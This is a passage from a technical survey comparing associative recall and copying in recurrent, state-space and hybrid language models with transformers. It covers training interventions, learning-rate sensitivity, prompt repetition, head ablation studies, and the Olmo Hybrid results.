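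### Copying before and after fine-tuning

Lindqvist and Orvieto next gave two of their language models a passage of web text twice in a row, with teacher forcing. DeltaNet represented the fixed-state models, and its state kept updating as usual during the second copy. Without the first copy, DeltaNet still predicts about half of the tokens correctly from the wording alone, so a score near 50% means that it gained almost nothing from having already read the passage.

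With passages of 2,048 tokens, the softmax model copied 95.4% of the tokens correctly and DeltaNet copied 56%. With 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet's accuracy was close to its level without the first passage. The softmax model's accuracy fell to 33% because the copy extended beyond the length of its training sequences.

After both models were fine-tuned on copying, DeltaNet reached 99.8% on passages of 4,096 tokens with the same architecture and state size, and the softmax model became perfect. DeltaNet did better than the softmax model on passages longer than those in the fine-tuning. Its score fell gradually to 62% at 16,384 tokens, while the softmax model's was already down to 3% at 8,192. Further training on longer passages raised DeltaNet's score to 98% at 16,384 tokens.

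This is the most direct evidence for learnability so far. A fixed-state model that had seemed unable to copy did so almost perfectly after suitable training. But the softmax model had learned to copy from ordinary text alone, so the architecture still matters, at least for what a model learns without special training.

Fine-tuning also lowered DeltaNet's accuracy on text without an earlier copy from 49.4% to 22.4%, leaving it of little use as a language model. The experiment doesn't show how much of this capacity a model could use while still predicting ordinary text well.

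### Training text that rewards recall

To find a better compromise, Lindqvist and Orvieto kept ordinary language-model training and made recall a larger part of it in two ways.

The first, sentence repetition, copies passages averaging 64 tokens to a later point in the same training sequence, always at a sentence boundary. This makes about 10% of the tokens copies and raises the share of AR hits from 1.7% to 2.9%.

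The second is a reweighted loss called Thresholded LongCE. For each token, the model computes the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the full context and once with at most 512 tokens of it. If the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by Δ, the token's weight in the loss is

w = min(e^Δ, 5) if Δ > 1, and w = 1 otherwise.

Since e^Δ is the ratio of the two probabilities, a token gets extra weight only if the longer context makes it more than 2.7 times as likely. A rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.4 gives the token four times its usual weight, while a rise from 0.3 to 0.5 leaves its weight unchanged. The method also leaves the weight at 1 when the shorter context has fewer than 128 tokens, and it divides by the total weight to keep the average at 1.

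The reweighting can strengthen the model's use of distant cues only if the model already uses them to some extent. If a distant cue would help but the model hasn't learned to use it, the two probabilities are about equal and the token gets no extra weight. Sentence repetition doesn't have this limitation, because it adds opportunities for recall whether or not the model can already use them.

The researchers introduced these changes for the last 20% of training, without adding any tokens or training steps. The table shows the results for KDA. The prefix column averages the results of all six recall tasks with four-word prompts.

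| Training of KDA | Document extraction | Question answering | Prefix prompts | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.0% | 30.2% | 43.6% | 2.344 |
| Sentence repetition | 31.1% | 30.7% | 58.7% | 2.356 |
| Reweighted loss | 29.5% | 35.2% | 51.7% | 2.377 |
| Both | 39.1% | 35.1% | 66.1% | 2.398 |

Across all four fixed-state models, the combination raised scores by an average of 18.5 points on document extraction and 5.2 points on question answering, but it also raised average perplexity on two language-modeling benchmarks by 2.0. KDA's average perplexity rose by 1.9, or about 7%.

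Using both methods from the start of training helped considerably more than introducing them late. KDA then reached 48.9% on document extraction, close to the 52.1% of the ordinarily trained softmax model, and its perplexity rose by 1.8, slightly less than with the late changes. In smaller KDA models with 62 million parameters, repetition throughout training improved accuracy on prefix prompts by 21.4 points, compared with 8.0 points for repetition during only the last 10% of training. Average loss rose by the same amount in both cases. Models may therefore learn recall better early in training, though each setting had only one training run.

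More repetition eventually stops helping. With 58% copied text, KDA scored lower on document extraction than with 10%, and its loss on ordinary text rose more than five times as much. Giving AR hits five times the usual weight helped less than the more general reweighting, even though AR hits are the tokens on which fixed-state models do worst.

### The same training for softmax attention

With both changes, all four fixed-state models had lower loss on distant AR hits than a softmax model with ordinary training, which Lindqvist and Orvieto describe as closing the long-distance gap. But the softmax model also improved when they gave it the same training. The table shows loss on AR hits at least 512 tokens back, as a difference from the ordinarily trained softmax model.

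| Training | Softmax | DeltaNet | Gated linear attention | Gated DeltaNet | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.39 | +0.33 |
| Sentence repetition | −0.02 | +0.35 | +0.37 | +0.30 | +0.23 |
| Reweighted loss | −0.35 | +0.01 | +0.08 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Both | −0.37 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

The like-for-like comparison is with the softmax value in the same row. With both changes, the fixed-state models still trail softmax by 0.22 to 0.34 nats, compared with 0.33 to 0.56 after ordinary training. This narrows the gap by 29% to 40%, depending on the model. The gap narrowed proportionally less on document extraction, where the softmax model rose from 52.1% to 65.4% and its lead over the average fixed-state model fell from 36 points to 31.

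Training therefore explains part of the recall gap between the two architectures, perhaps a third of it on distant AR hits. The rest may come from an architectural limit, or from models learning recall inefficiently even with this training. The large gain from an early start makes the second explanation plausible, but Lindqvist and Orvieto did not train a softmax model with both changes from the beginning, so their best KDA model has no matching comparison.

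Sentence repetition lowered the fixed-state models' loss on these tokens by 0.10 to 0.19 nats but hardly changed the softmax model's. Apparently, the softmax model had already learned from ordinary text to use repeated passages, while the fixed-state models had more to learn.

### Right tokens, wrong answers

Better recall of individual tokens doesn't always lead to correct answers. Lindqvist and Orvieto hid a number, an identifier or a pair of words in texts of about 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens and asked for it at the end. With teacher forcing, ordinarily trained KDA already predicted 92% of the answer tokens correctly, but it produced the complete answer only 37% of the time. If a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each token of a 20-token identifier right, it gets the whole identifier right only 36% of the time.

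Introducing both changes late in training raised the share of complete answers to only 39% with the standard prompt. When the prompt repeated the exact words before the hidden item, the share rose from 53% to 67%. With both changes from the start of training, KDA reached 54% with the standard prompt and 84% with the exact words.

Some results are erratic. After the combined training, Gated DeltaNet's accuracy at finding a number in a text of 4,000 tokens fell from 72% to 4% with one prompt and rose from 62% to 88% with another. The KDA model with both changes from the start found such numbers 99% of the time at 2,000 tokens, 40% at 4,000 and 97% at 8,000. If the state were too small, accuracy would not recover at 8,000 tokens, so these failures probably come from how the model processes the prompt or begins its answer.

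On two harder tests with several hidden items, the fixed-state models gave almost no correct answers with any prompt. Softmax attention scored up to 99% on one of these tests and 62% on the other when given the exact words as a cue. The changes in training did not close that gap.

### Learning rates

A model can also fail to learn recall because of a badly chosen learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, trained more than 3,000 small models to study this. On MQAR, attention worked well over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and the gated convolution model Hyena scored near zero at most rates and almost perfectly within a narrow range, which the coarser search in *Zoology* could miss. With a finer search, Mamba solved sequences much longer than its vector dimension.

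They found the same narrow range when Mamba learned to copy. The shape of the model also mattered:

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Copying accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

With Mamba's usual settings, the total state grows with the number of layers times the width. The 24-layer model therefore had about 45% more total state than the wide 12-layer model, but copied far worse. The wide model has more state in each layer, which may be what copying needs. Whatever the reason, adding layers to Mamba to match it to a transformer can understate how well Mamba can recall.

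DeltaNet tolerated different learning rates almost as well as attention, while Mamba-2 was only slightly more tolerant than Mamba. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that decay causes the difference. When a forget gate shrinks an old token's contribution to almost nothing, it shrinks the training signal for that token by the same factor. The model then learns little about storing distant information, so training does little to open the gate. DeltaNet has no such gate. The same explanation would account for why Lindqvist and Orvieto's gated layers learned MQAR more slowly. However, DeltaNet differs from Mamba in other ways too, and neither paper tests the explanation directly.

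Okpekpe and Orvieto argue that the two kinds of model differ mainly in how they train, and little in what they can express. That is too strong as a general conclusion, because the proofs about fixed-size states hold at any learning rate and the experiments, as the researchers acknowledge, use only artificial tasks.

A later study, *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (Cooper, Ma and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same sensitivity to learning rate. It tested eight-layer models on associative recall with two-token keys. Models made only of Mamba layers tolerated a wide range of learning rates, although some hybrids with mostly Mamba layers had a very narrow best range. This study used deeper models and a different task, which may explain the disagreement. The pure Mamba models' wide range is also less reassuring because it led only to mediocre recall, below that of the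 best hybrids.

*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* adds a third result, from very small one-layer models without a short convolution. With 32 pairs, a better learning rate raised Gated DeltaNet from 52% to 87%, but the same search never got Mamba-2 above 17%. Okpekpe and Orvieto report 98% for a well-tuned one-layer Mamba without its convolution. The later paper's researchers used their own version of Mamba-2, which they say trains less well than the official one, so the question remains open. Together, the three studies strengthen the earlier concern that Lu and colleagues used one learning rate for all designs of a given size.

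### Short distances before long ones

The order of training examples can determine whether a fixed-state model learns to recall at all. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* includes a test with distractors in which two-layer models had to remember four pairs until a single question at the end. A fixed-state model scored 2.1%, close to the 1.9% expected from guessing, while a softmax model of the same depth solved the task. The state had enough room for the four pairs, since similar layers could store 32.

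The researchers then varied the distance between the pairs and the question during training to include short distances. The best run of the same architecture reached 100%. Seven of ten runs succeeded, compared with one in ten when training used more questions per sequence but no shorter distances. These models processed the text in both directions, but models that processed it only from left to right did about as well with the varied distances.

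Longer texts required a more careful schedule. With 512 tokens, gradually increasing the distance on a fixed timetable failed in all six runs. All six runs succeeded when the distance increased only while the model's accuracy held up. This is a small experiment on artificial data, but it shows the same pattern as the copying test, in that a fixed-state model can appear unable to recall when training has only failed to find the solution.

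### Reading the prompt twice

A change to the prompt can improve recall without any training. In *Just read twice*, Arora and colleagues gave 16 pretrained recurrent models the document followed by the question, then repeated both, so that the question could affect what the models stored on the second pass. Accuracy on six recall tasks rose by 11 points on average, even though the prompts were twice as long.

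Their theory gives a reason to expect this. In their task of comparing two lists, a suitable recurrent model that reads the input twice needs only enough memory for the shorter list, regardless of which list comes first. In a prompt, the question usually corresponds to the shorter list and the document to the longer one.

But Transformers gained nearly as much. The table compares 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on the same text. Based combines linear attention with short attention windows.

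| Model | Training tokens | Prompt once | Prompt twice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10 billion | 42.5% | 51.1% | 8.6 |
| Mamba | 10 billion | 25.1% | 38.2% | 13.1 |
| Based | 10 billion | 31.8% | 44.2% | 12.4 |
| Transformer | 50 billion | 47.8% | 57.8% | 10.0 |
| Mamba | 50 billion | 34.7% | 46.5% | 11.8 |
| Based | 50 billion | 40.3% | 51.8% | 11.5 |

After 50 billion training tokens, the Based model given the prompt twice beat the transformer given it once. When both got the prompt twice, the transformer led by 6 points.

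Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, found a similar effect in seven commercial models tested in early 2025, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. With reasoning turned off, repeating the prompt significantly improved 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and made none significantly worse. In one test, the model had to give the 25th name in a list of 50, and the question came after the list. Repetition raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21% to 97%. Adding the same amount of meaningless padding did not help. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made little difference, perhaps because they often restate the question themselves.

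Leviathan and colleagues attribute the gain to the order of processing, since earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones. This limit applies to softmax attention too. The key-value cache stores keys and values for every token of the document, but the model computes them before it reaches the question. In the second copy, the document's tokens can attend to the question, so their keys and values can reflect it.

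Repetition can therefore improve both how a recurrent model represents the document and how it selects what to keep. The transformer's gain is a rough estimate of the first effect. Among models trained on the same text, Mamba and Based gained only 1.5 to 4.5 points more than the transformer, so most of their improvement may have little to do with the limits of a fixed state.

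## Disabling and replacing heads in trained models

Changes in training narrow the recall gap but don't show where in a model it arises. To locate it, researchers can disable or replace individual heads in a trained model and measure which abilities change. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) did both with transformers, state-space models and hybrids. They conclude that the gap comes from a handful of heads, and that transformers and state-space models retrieve information through the same two-step mechanism.

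### Gathering and aggregating

One of their examples is an MMLU-style multiple-choice question. It asks for the central node of a wireless network and lists four options on separate lines: A. WPA, B. Access Point, C. WAP, D. Access Port. The model has to find the letter next to "Access Point", the correct answer.

First, a gather head condenses each option into a single token. At the line break that ends option B, the head attends to the letter and the words on that line, so its output there combines "B" with "Access Point". It does the same at the other three line breaks. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the last token of the prompt compares its query with the four line breaks, puts most of its weight on the second, and so passes on the letter B.

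A gather head reaches back only a few tokens, so a short attention window or a small recurrent state could do the same job. An aggregate head has to pick out one summary among several, possibly from far back, so direct access and sharp attention should matter more there.

### Two heads in a pruned model

Bick and colleagues began by removing layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer transformer. Its average score on six knowledge benchmarks fell steadily, but its MMLU accuracy held up as long as the first 18 layers remained and collapsed when they removed the 18th.

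They then switched off every head in the last two layers of the 18-layer model except one gather head and one aggregate head. MMLU accuracy was still 66%. Without either of these two heads, it fell to about 25%, which is what guessing would give.

They repeated the test on two models without attention. Llamba-8B is a Mamba-2 model distilled from Llama, meaning it was trained to imitate Llama's outputs. Falcon-Mamba-7B uses the original Mamba layer, in which each channel acts as a tiny head. The table shows MMLU accuracy in the pruned models.

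| Pruned model | Heads kept (gather + aggregate) | Both kinds on | Gather off | Aggregate off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 + 1 | 66.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Llamba-8B | 1 + 2 | 58.9% | 42.2% | 38.0% | 29.8% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 + 4 | 52.3% | 35.9% | 39.4% | 25.0% |

To test whether these heads gather and aggregate, the researchers restricted which tokens the heads could read. Gather heads could read only tokens within the same option, and aggregate heads could read only the final token of each option. The researchers report that all three models kept their accuracy.

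The knowledge scores barely changed when the heads were turned off, which Bick and colleagues take as a sign that the heads do retrieval and little else. But those scores had little room to fall, because pruning had already reduced them to between 37% and 39%. Guessing would give about 33%, since four of the six benchmarks usually offer four choices and the other two offer two.

The large effect of a single head also depends on the pruning. Every other head in the last two remaining layers was turned off and all later layers were removed, so nothing else could perform the same function.

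### The same test in complete models

The results for complete models are stronger evidence. To rank the heads, Bick and colleagues used a lookup task in which the prompt lists words with numbers, such as "scallops:84", and then asks for the number paired with one word. With 20 pairs, the complete Llama model answered 85.6% correctly. Switching off the gather head found earlier lowered accuracy to 76%, and switching off the aggregate head lowered it to 62%, so other heads can evidently do part of the lookup.

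The researchers then switched off the highest-ranked heads in groups. The Llama models are transformers, and the Llamba models have no attention.

| Model | MMLU, all heads on | 10 heads off | 20 heads off | 30 heads off | Knowledge, all on | Knowledge, 30 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.3 | 53.1 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 60.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1 | 61.9 | 38.1 | 38.7 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
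| Llamba-3B | 52.5 | 42.6 | 41.3 | 41.2 | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| Llamba-8B | 60.7 | 59.6 | 59.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 68.2 |

The larger Llama model has 1,024 heads. Switching off 20 of them lowered its MMLU score by 30 points but lowered its scores on the knowledge benchmarks by fewer than 4, although this model's scores there were high enough to fall much further. With 30 heads off, its score also fell from 27% to 8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 91% to 74% on SWDE, which tests extracting facts from web pages.

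The format of a question affects how much these heads matter. Switching off 20 heads lowered the model's score on a set of science questions from 55% to 47% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers, and from 84% to 49% when the model had to write its answer in a conversation. This fits the earlier finding that Mamba-2 did much worse on MMLU when it had to answer with a letter.

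Llamba-8B lost very little, and Bick and colleagues infer that recurrent models spread retrieval over many weak heads. That's plausible, but Llamba-3B lost 10 points when its first ten heads were disabled, more than the Llama model of the same size. Llamba-8B also scored only 20% on SWDE before any heads were disabled, so its small loss there is weak evidence for the inference. The ranking can also miss important heads that have a substitute, because it comes from switching off one head at a time.

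A single space at the end of the prompt changes how concentrated retrieval appears to be in a few heads. If the lookup prompt ends right after "is", with no space before the expected number, individual heads have clear effects with 20 to 30 pairs. With the more natural final space, similar effects appear only with much longer lists, perhaps because the model then uses more heads. Bick and colleagues ranked the heads using prompts without the space. The heads they chose also affected other benchmarks, so the ranking is useful, but the number of heads a model needs depends on the prompt as well as the model.

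### Smoother weights in recurrent heads

A recurrent head has no attention weights, but researchers can compute how strongly each earlier token contributes to its output, as in the sum form of linear attention. Bick and colleagues plotted these contributions next to Llama's attention weights. In Llama's gather heads, the weights ended sharply at the edges of an option, while in the state-space models' gather heads, tokens outside the option also contributed. The recurrent aggregate heads put weight on the right summary tokens, but also on their neighbors.

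Their explanation is that a continuously updated state blurs the boundaries between tokens. This agrees with the retraining experiments in which flatter softmax weights hurt performance. But the plots alone can't show that the blur causes the errors or that a recurrent head couldn't learn sharper weights.

In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) found a related difference in intact models. They trained simple classifiers to predict where in the prompt the answer was, using only the model's internal vector at the last token. On average, the classifiers worked better for transformers than for state-space models, and they also worked well for hybrids. The answer's position was therefore easier to read from models with attention, but the models also differed in size and training data.

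### Induction in one layer or two

A study of much smaller models seemed at first to find different mechanisms in the two architectures. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained shallow models on associative recall with 32 pairs and one question. (The lead author is Aryaman Arora, not the Simran Arora of *Zoology*.)

Suppose the input is A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, and the correct answer is 3. The researchers corrupted the first C, which made the correct answer very unlikely. They then copied one internal vector between the first and second layers from the uncorrupted run into the corrupted one, and checked whether this restored the correct answer. If the vector at the token 3 restores it, the first layer must have attached the key C to its value, leaving the lookup to the second layer. If the vector at the final C restores it,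 the first layer had already completed the lookup.

The table shows the average probability of the correct answer, in percent, for models of width 256. Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention.

| Model | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the final query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
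| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Softmax attention and Based solved the task in two layers, as induction heads do, while Mamba and DeltaNet needed only one. In Mamba, the short convolution connected each key with its value before the recurrence did the lookup. It usually combined their information at the next key in the list rather than at the value. Shortening the convolution to one token or removing it made Mamba fail completely.

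Much of the apparent difference therefore comes from the placement of the convolution, which is in a separate layer in Based but in the same layer as the recurrence in Mamba. Aryaman Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba also performs a kind of induction.

The second task separates the key and value by varying distances, as in "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", which should continue with "John". Mamba learned this task even without its convolution, reaching 93.4% at width 256, and it used two layers in the same way as attention.

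This helps reconcile the results from small and large models. Answer options in MMLU vary in length, so a four-token convolution can't reliably connect a letter with the end of its line, and an earlier layer has to do it. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to shallow models and artificial tasks, but the task with varying distances suggests that it may matter more whether the items to connect are adjacent.

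### Switching off attention in hybrids

In a hybrid model, either kind of layer could in principle do the retrieval. Bick and colleagues tested Zamba-2, a 7-billion-parameter model made mostly of Mamba-2 layers. They blocked nine attention heads from reading earlier text at the last token of the prompt. The heads could still gather information at every other position, and the Mamba-2 layers were unchanged. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge score stayed at about 70%. This model relied on attention for the aggregate step.

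Zani, Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval*, switched off all the attention in Google's hybrid model RecurrentGemma-2B. The model could no longer find a sentence hidden in a long text, although its general writing quality fell only modestly. Keeping 2 of the 10 heads in each attention layer was nearly enough to preserve retrieval.

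A follow-up, *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025), found the same total failure in a larger RecurrentGemma and in Jamba, a 51-billion-parameter hybrid. Repeating the prompt didn't help. Without attention, Jamba lost about 42 points on MMLU but only 7 on GLUE, a set of basic language tasks. With 5 of the 32 heads kept in each attention layer, it lost 6 points on MMLU. The paper describes Jamba's retrieval with so few heads as near-perfect in one place and as a complete failure in another.

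Michalak and Abreu conclude that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval, which goes further than their evidence. If recurrent layers gather information and attention layers aggregate it, switching off attention would make retrieval fail completely even though the recurrent layers still work. Michalak and Abreu acknowledge that each change to the model also distorts the input to every later layer.

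RecurrentGemma's attention is not a test of full-sequence visibility either, because it covers only the latest 2,048 tokens. One of their experiments on the 2-billion-parameter version says more about sharpness. While the model was writing its answer, they altered the attention weights on the text before it:

| Attention weights while answering | Retrieval score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.3% |
| Original weights on the hidden sentence, zero elsewhere | 85.7% |
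| Equal weights on the hidden sentence, zero elsewhere | 3.7% |
| Zero on the hidden sentence, unchanged elsewhere | 3.7% |

Removing the irrelevant text helped considerably, so that text had been lowering the unaltered model's accuracy. But directing the heads to the right sentence didn't help when they weighted all its tokens equally. The original weights peaked on the exact token that the model should produce next. This suggests that a copying head has to select single tokens, not just find the right passage. The test used 100 prompts with one hidden sentence, and forcing equal weights on every head is a crude change that wasn't part of the model's training.

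The roles of linear and softmax attention layers are not equally distinct in all hybrids. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports results for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, which has 18 linear attention layers and 6 softmax attention layers. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 48.9% to 25.0% without the linear layers and to 21.4% without the softmax layers, and its GSM8K score fell from 35% to zero in both cases. Removing so much of a small model probably breaks the whole model, so we can learn little from these near-chance scores about what each kind of layer does.

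What a layer does can also depend on what the other layers did during training. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) followed hybrids that combine sliding-window attention with full attention. Retrieval heads began to form earlier in the full attention layers when the window was small. Fewer formed with a window of 2,048 tokens, apparently because the window already covered most of the text they would have learned from. Recurrent layers in hybrids may likewise have had little pressure to learn retrieval, and switching off attention after training doesn't give them a chance to learn it.

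### Replacing one recurrent layer

The opposite experiment is to put attention into a recurrent model. Bick and colleagues trained a Mamba-2 layer to imitate each layer of Llama-3.1-8B separately, then stacked the trained layers into a complete model. It scored 64% on the knowledge benchmarks, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%.

They then put the original Llama layers back one at a time, without any further training. Most layers had little effect on MMLU accuracy or lowered it. The 18th layer, which contains the aggregate head from the pruning experiment, raised it to 50%. Restoring only that head raised accuracy to 44%, and adding a second aggregate head from the same layer raised it to 50%, closing half of the gap.

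This is more direct evidence for the importance of aggregate heads than switching them off, because damage alone can't raise a score. But it doesn't show that recurrent heads can't aggregate. The layers had never trained together, so errors in one could disrupt the next layer. Llamba-8B, which has the same recurrent architecture and no attention, scored 60.7% on MMLU after end-to-end training. On this benchmark, training the layers together helped more than restoring the best attention layer.

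### Ten attention heads out of 512

The same researchers, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), later combined head replacement with full training in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*. They ranked the 512 heads of Llama-3.2-1B by how much lookup accuracy fell without each one. They kept the highest-ranked heads, replaced the rest with Mamba-2 heads, and trained the hybrid to imitate the original model.

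| Attention heads kept | Lookup task | SWDE | MMLU | GSM8K | Share of the original's retrieval average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 39.2 | 25.1 | 49% |
| 5 | 90.0 | 66.0 | 40.3 | 30.0 | 88% |
| 10 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 42.1 | 34.4 | 95% |
| 20 | 99.3 | 72.5 | 43.0 | 34.0 | 96% |
| 512 (same training) | 99.4 | 75.3 | 45.0 | 35.8 | 98% |
| Original model | 99.3 | 78.6 | 46.0 | 33.1 | 100% |

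The last column also includes LAMBADA, a test of predicting the final word of a passage. On knowledge benchmarks, even the model with no attention heads matched the original. Results were similar for a second transformer, Qwen2-1.5B, where ten heads were enough to keep 96% of its retrieval average.

The 95% figure somewhat overstates the general benefit because the average includes the lookup task used to choose the heads. Without that task, ten heads still raise the share from 66% to 93%. Most of the remaining improvement is on SWDE, while MMLU rises by only 3 points. So with full training, a model without attention can learn to match answers with letters fairly well, but it still can't reliably extract facts from a document.

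Which heads remain matters more than how many. With 96 attention heads in three evenly spaced layers, the share ranged from 82% to 95.5%, depending on the layers. The best choice included two of the layers with the most important retrieval heads. Ten well-chosen heads did about as well as the best set of 96.

Most heads in these models therefore don't need direct access to the whole text, as long as a few have it. Those few still use softmax attention with a complete key-value cache, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sharpness from that of growing memory. It also starts from a transformer that learned to retrieve with attention in every layer, and ten attention heads might not learn the same skill in a model trained from scratch. Bick and colleagues tested no model above 3 billion parameters.

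With attention handling retrieval, the recurrent heads needed less memory, but they still contributed. When the researchers cut the Mamba-2 state to an eighth of its size in a version with 20 attention heads, accuracy on SWDE fell only slightly, from 72.5% to 71.0%, while accuracy on the lookup task fell from 99% to 90%. At a sixteenth of the original size, lookup accuracy was 73%. They also switched off heads one at a time in the version with the full-size state, and found that 11 of the 20 attention heads and 5 of the 492 recurrent heads were critical for lookup.

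## Full-size comparisons of transformers and hybrid models

Bick and colleagues' hybrids had at most 3 billion parameters and learned to retrieve by imitating an already trained transformer. Developers of large models have to choose the layers before training on trillions of tokens. Merrill and colleagues built Olmo Hybrid, which the Allen Institute for AI and its partners presented in April 2026, to compare it with the transformer Olmo 3. This is one of the few controlled comparisons at that scale.

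### Replacing the sliding-window layers

Three of every four layers in Olmo 3 restrict attention to a sliding window, and the fourth uses full attention. Merrill and colleagues replaced the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet and kept the full-attention layers. They adjusted the size and number of heads to keep training speed and parameter count close (7.0 billion for the hybrid, 6.8 billion for Olmo 3), and trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens with nearly the same settings.

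The hybrid reached the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. These savings are large partly because loss falls very slowly near the end of training, when the two models' average losses on held-out text were 2.14 and 2.17 nats.

The table shows scores after pretraining and after mid-training, a shorter stage on more carefully selected data.

| Model and stage | Math | Code | Science, multiple choice | Other multiple choice | Open questions |
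|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 23.3 | 19.6 | 64.0 | 71.9 | 68.5 |
| Olmo Hybrid, pretraining | 27.0 | 17.1 | 67.4 | 75.5 | 66.8 |
| Olmo 3, mid-training | 59.8 | 32.1 | 67.3 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| Olmo Hybrid, mid-training | 61.2 | 32.9 | 70.9 | 81.3 | 73.6 |

The hybrid scored lower than the transformer on code and open questions after pretraining, but higher in all five groups after mid-training. The mid-training comparison is less controlled because the hybrid was trained on a lightly filtered data mixture with a doubled batch size.

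Both models keep full attention in a quarter of their layers, so this experiment does not compare attention with pure recurrence. It suggests that once some layers can access the whole text, the model works better if the other layers keep a compressed record of all of it than if they keep exact copies of the last few thousand tokens.

### RULER and the change of position encoding

Olmo Hybrid's best-known result is on RULER, a set of artificial tasks that require finding and combining items in long texts. At 64,000 tokens, it scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. But the two models handled position differently. Olmo 3 used YaRN, which adapts rotary encoding to texts longer than those in earlier training. The released hybrid used DroPE, which removes rotary encoding after mid-training. Merrill and colleagues also tested the hybrid with YaRN:

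| Model | Position method | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

With YaRN in both models, the hybrid leads by 6 points at 64,000 tokens, so more than half of the 14-point difference comes from DroPE. In the same setup at 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 leads by 3 points. Another table in the same paper lists Olmo 3's score at 64,000 tokens as 67.8, so a difference of a few points may not be reliable.

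Merrill and colleagues suspect that DroPE suits hybrids because the recurrent layers already convey token order. That may be right, but they report no test of DroPE on Olmo 3, and a model without recurrent layers can benefit from a similar change. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* describes a model with 665 million parameters that alternates full attention with attention over 128-token windows. Training it without rotary encoding in the full-attention layers raised its RULER score at 16,000 tokens from 46.1 to 52.9.

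### What recurrent layers contribute to long-range recall

Merrill and colleagues attribute the better RULER scores to the recurrent layers. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* suggests that this contribution may be indirect. It compares a transformer with six hybrids that alternate full-attention layers with layers of another type. In three hybrids, the other layers use attention limited to a window of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. In the remaining three, they use Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2, or Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention with a fixed decay rate. The main experiments used models with 15 to 104 million parameters, excluding embeddings.

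All seven designs had nearly the same loss on ordinary text. Their losses on tokens that depend on distant context differed considerably early in training, but most of the difference disappeared with more data. The researchers then limited how far back each kind of layer could reach in the trained hybrids. Limiting full attention to about 2,048 tokens made long-context predictions much worse in every hybrid, while limiting the other layers to the same distance had little effect. Even the Gated DeltaNet layers apparently stored little that the model needed from further back.

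One possible reason why replacing window layers would improve long-range recall is that large windows delay the formation of retrieval heads. Olmo 3's windows cover 4,096 tokens, twice as many as the largest in the study, so removing them may have led the remaining attention layers to learn retrieval better. This is only a conjecture, because the small hybrids had mostly caught up after 1,000 training tokens per parameter, and Olmo 3 trained on nearly 900.

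### Models with no attention

Merrill and colleagues did compare attention with pure recurrence in smaller models. They trained several designs on the same data at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. The table shows the largest models' average loss on math, code and question-answering tasks, in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

| Recurrent layers | Share of full-attention layers | Loss |
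|---|---|---|
| None (transformer) | 100% | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 50% | 0.674 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 25% | 0.669 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 12.5% | 0.675 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0% | 0.677 |
| Mamba-2 | 25% | 0.698 |
| Mamba-2 | 0% | 0.718 |

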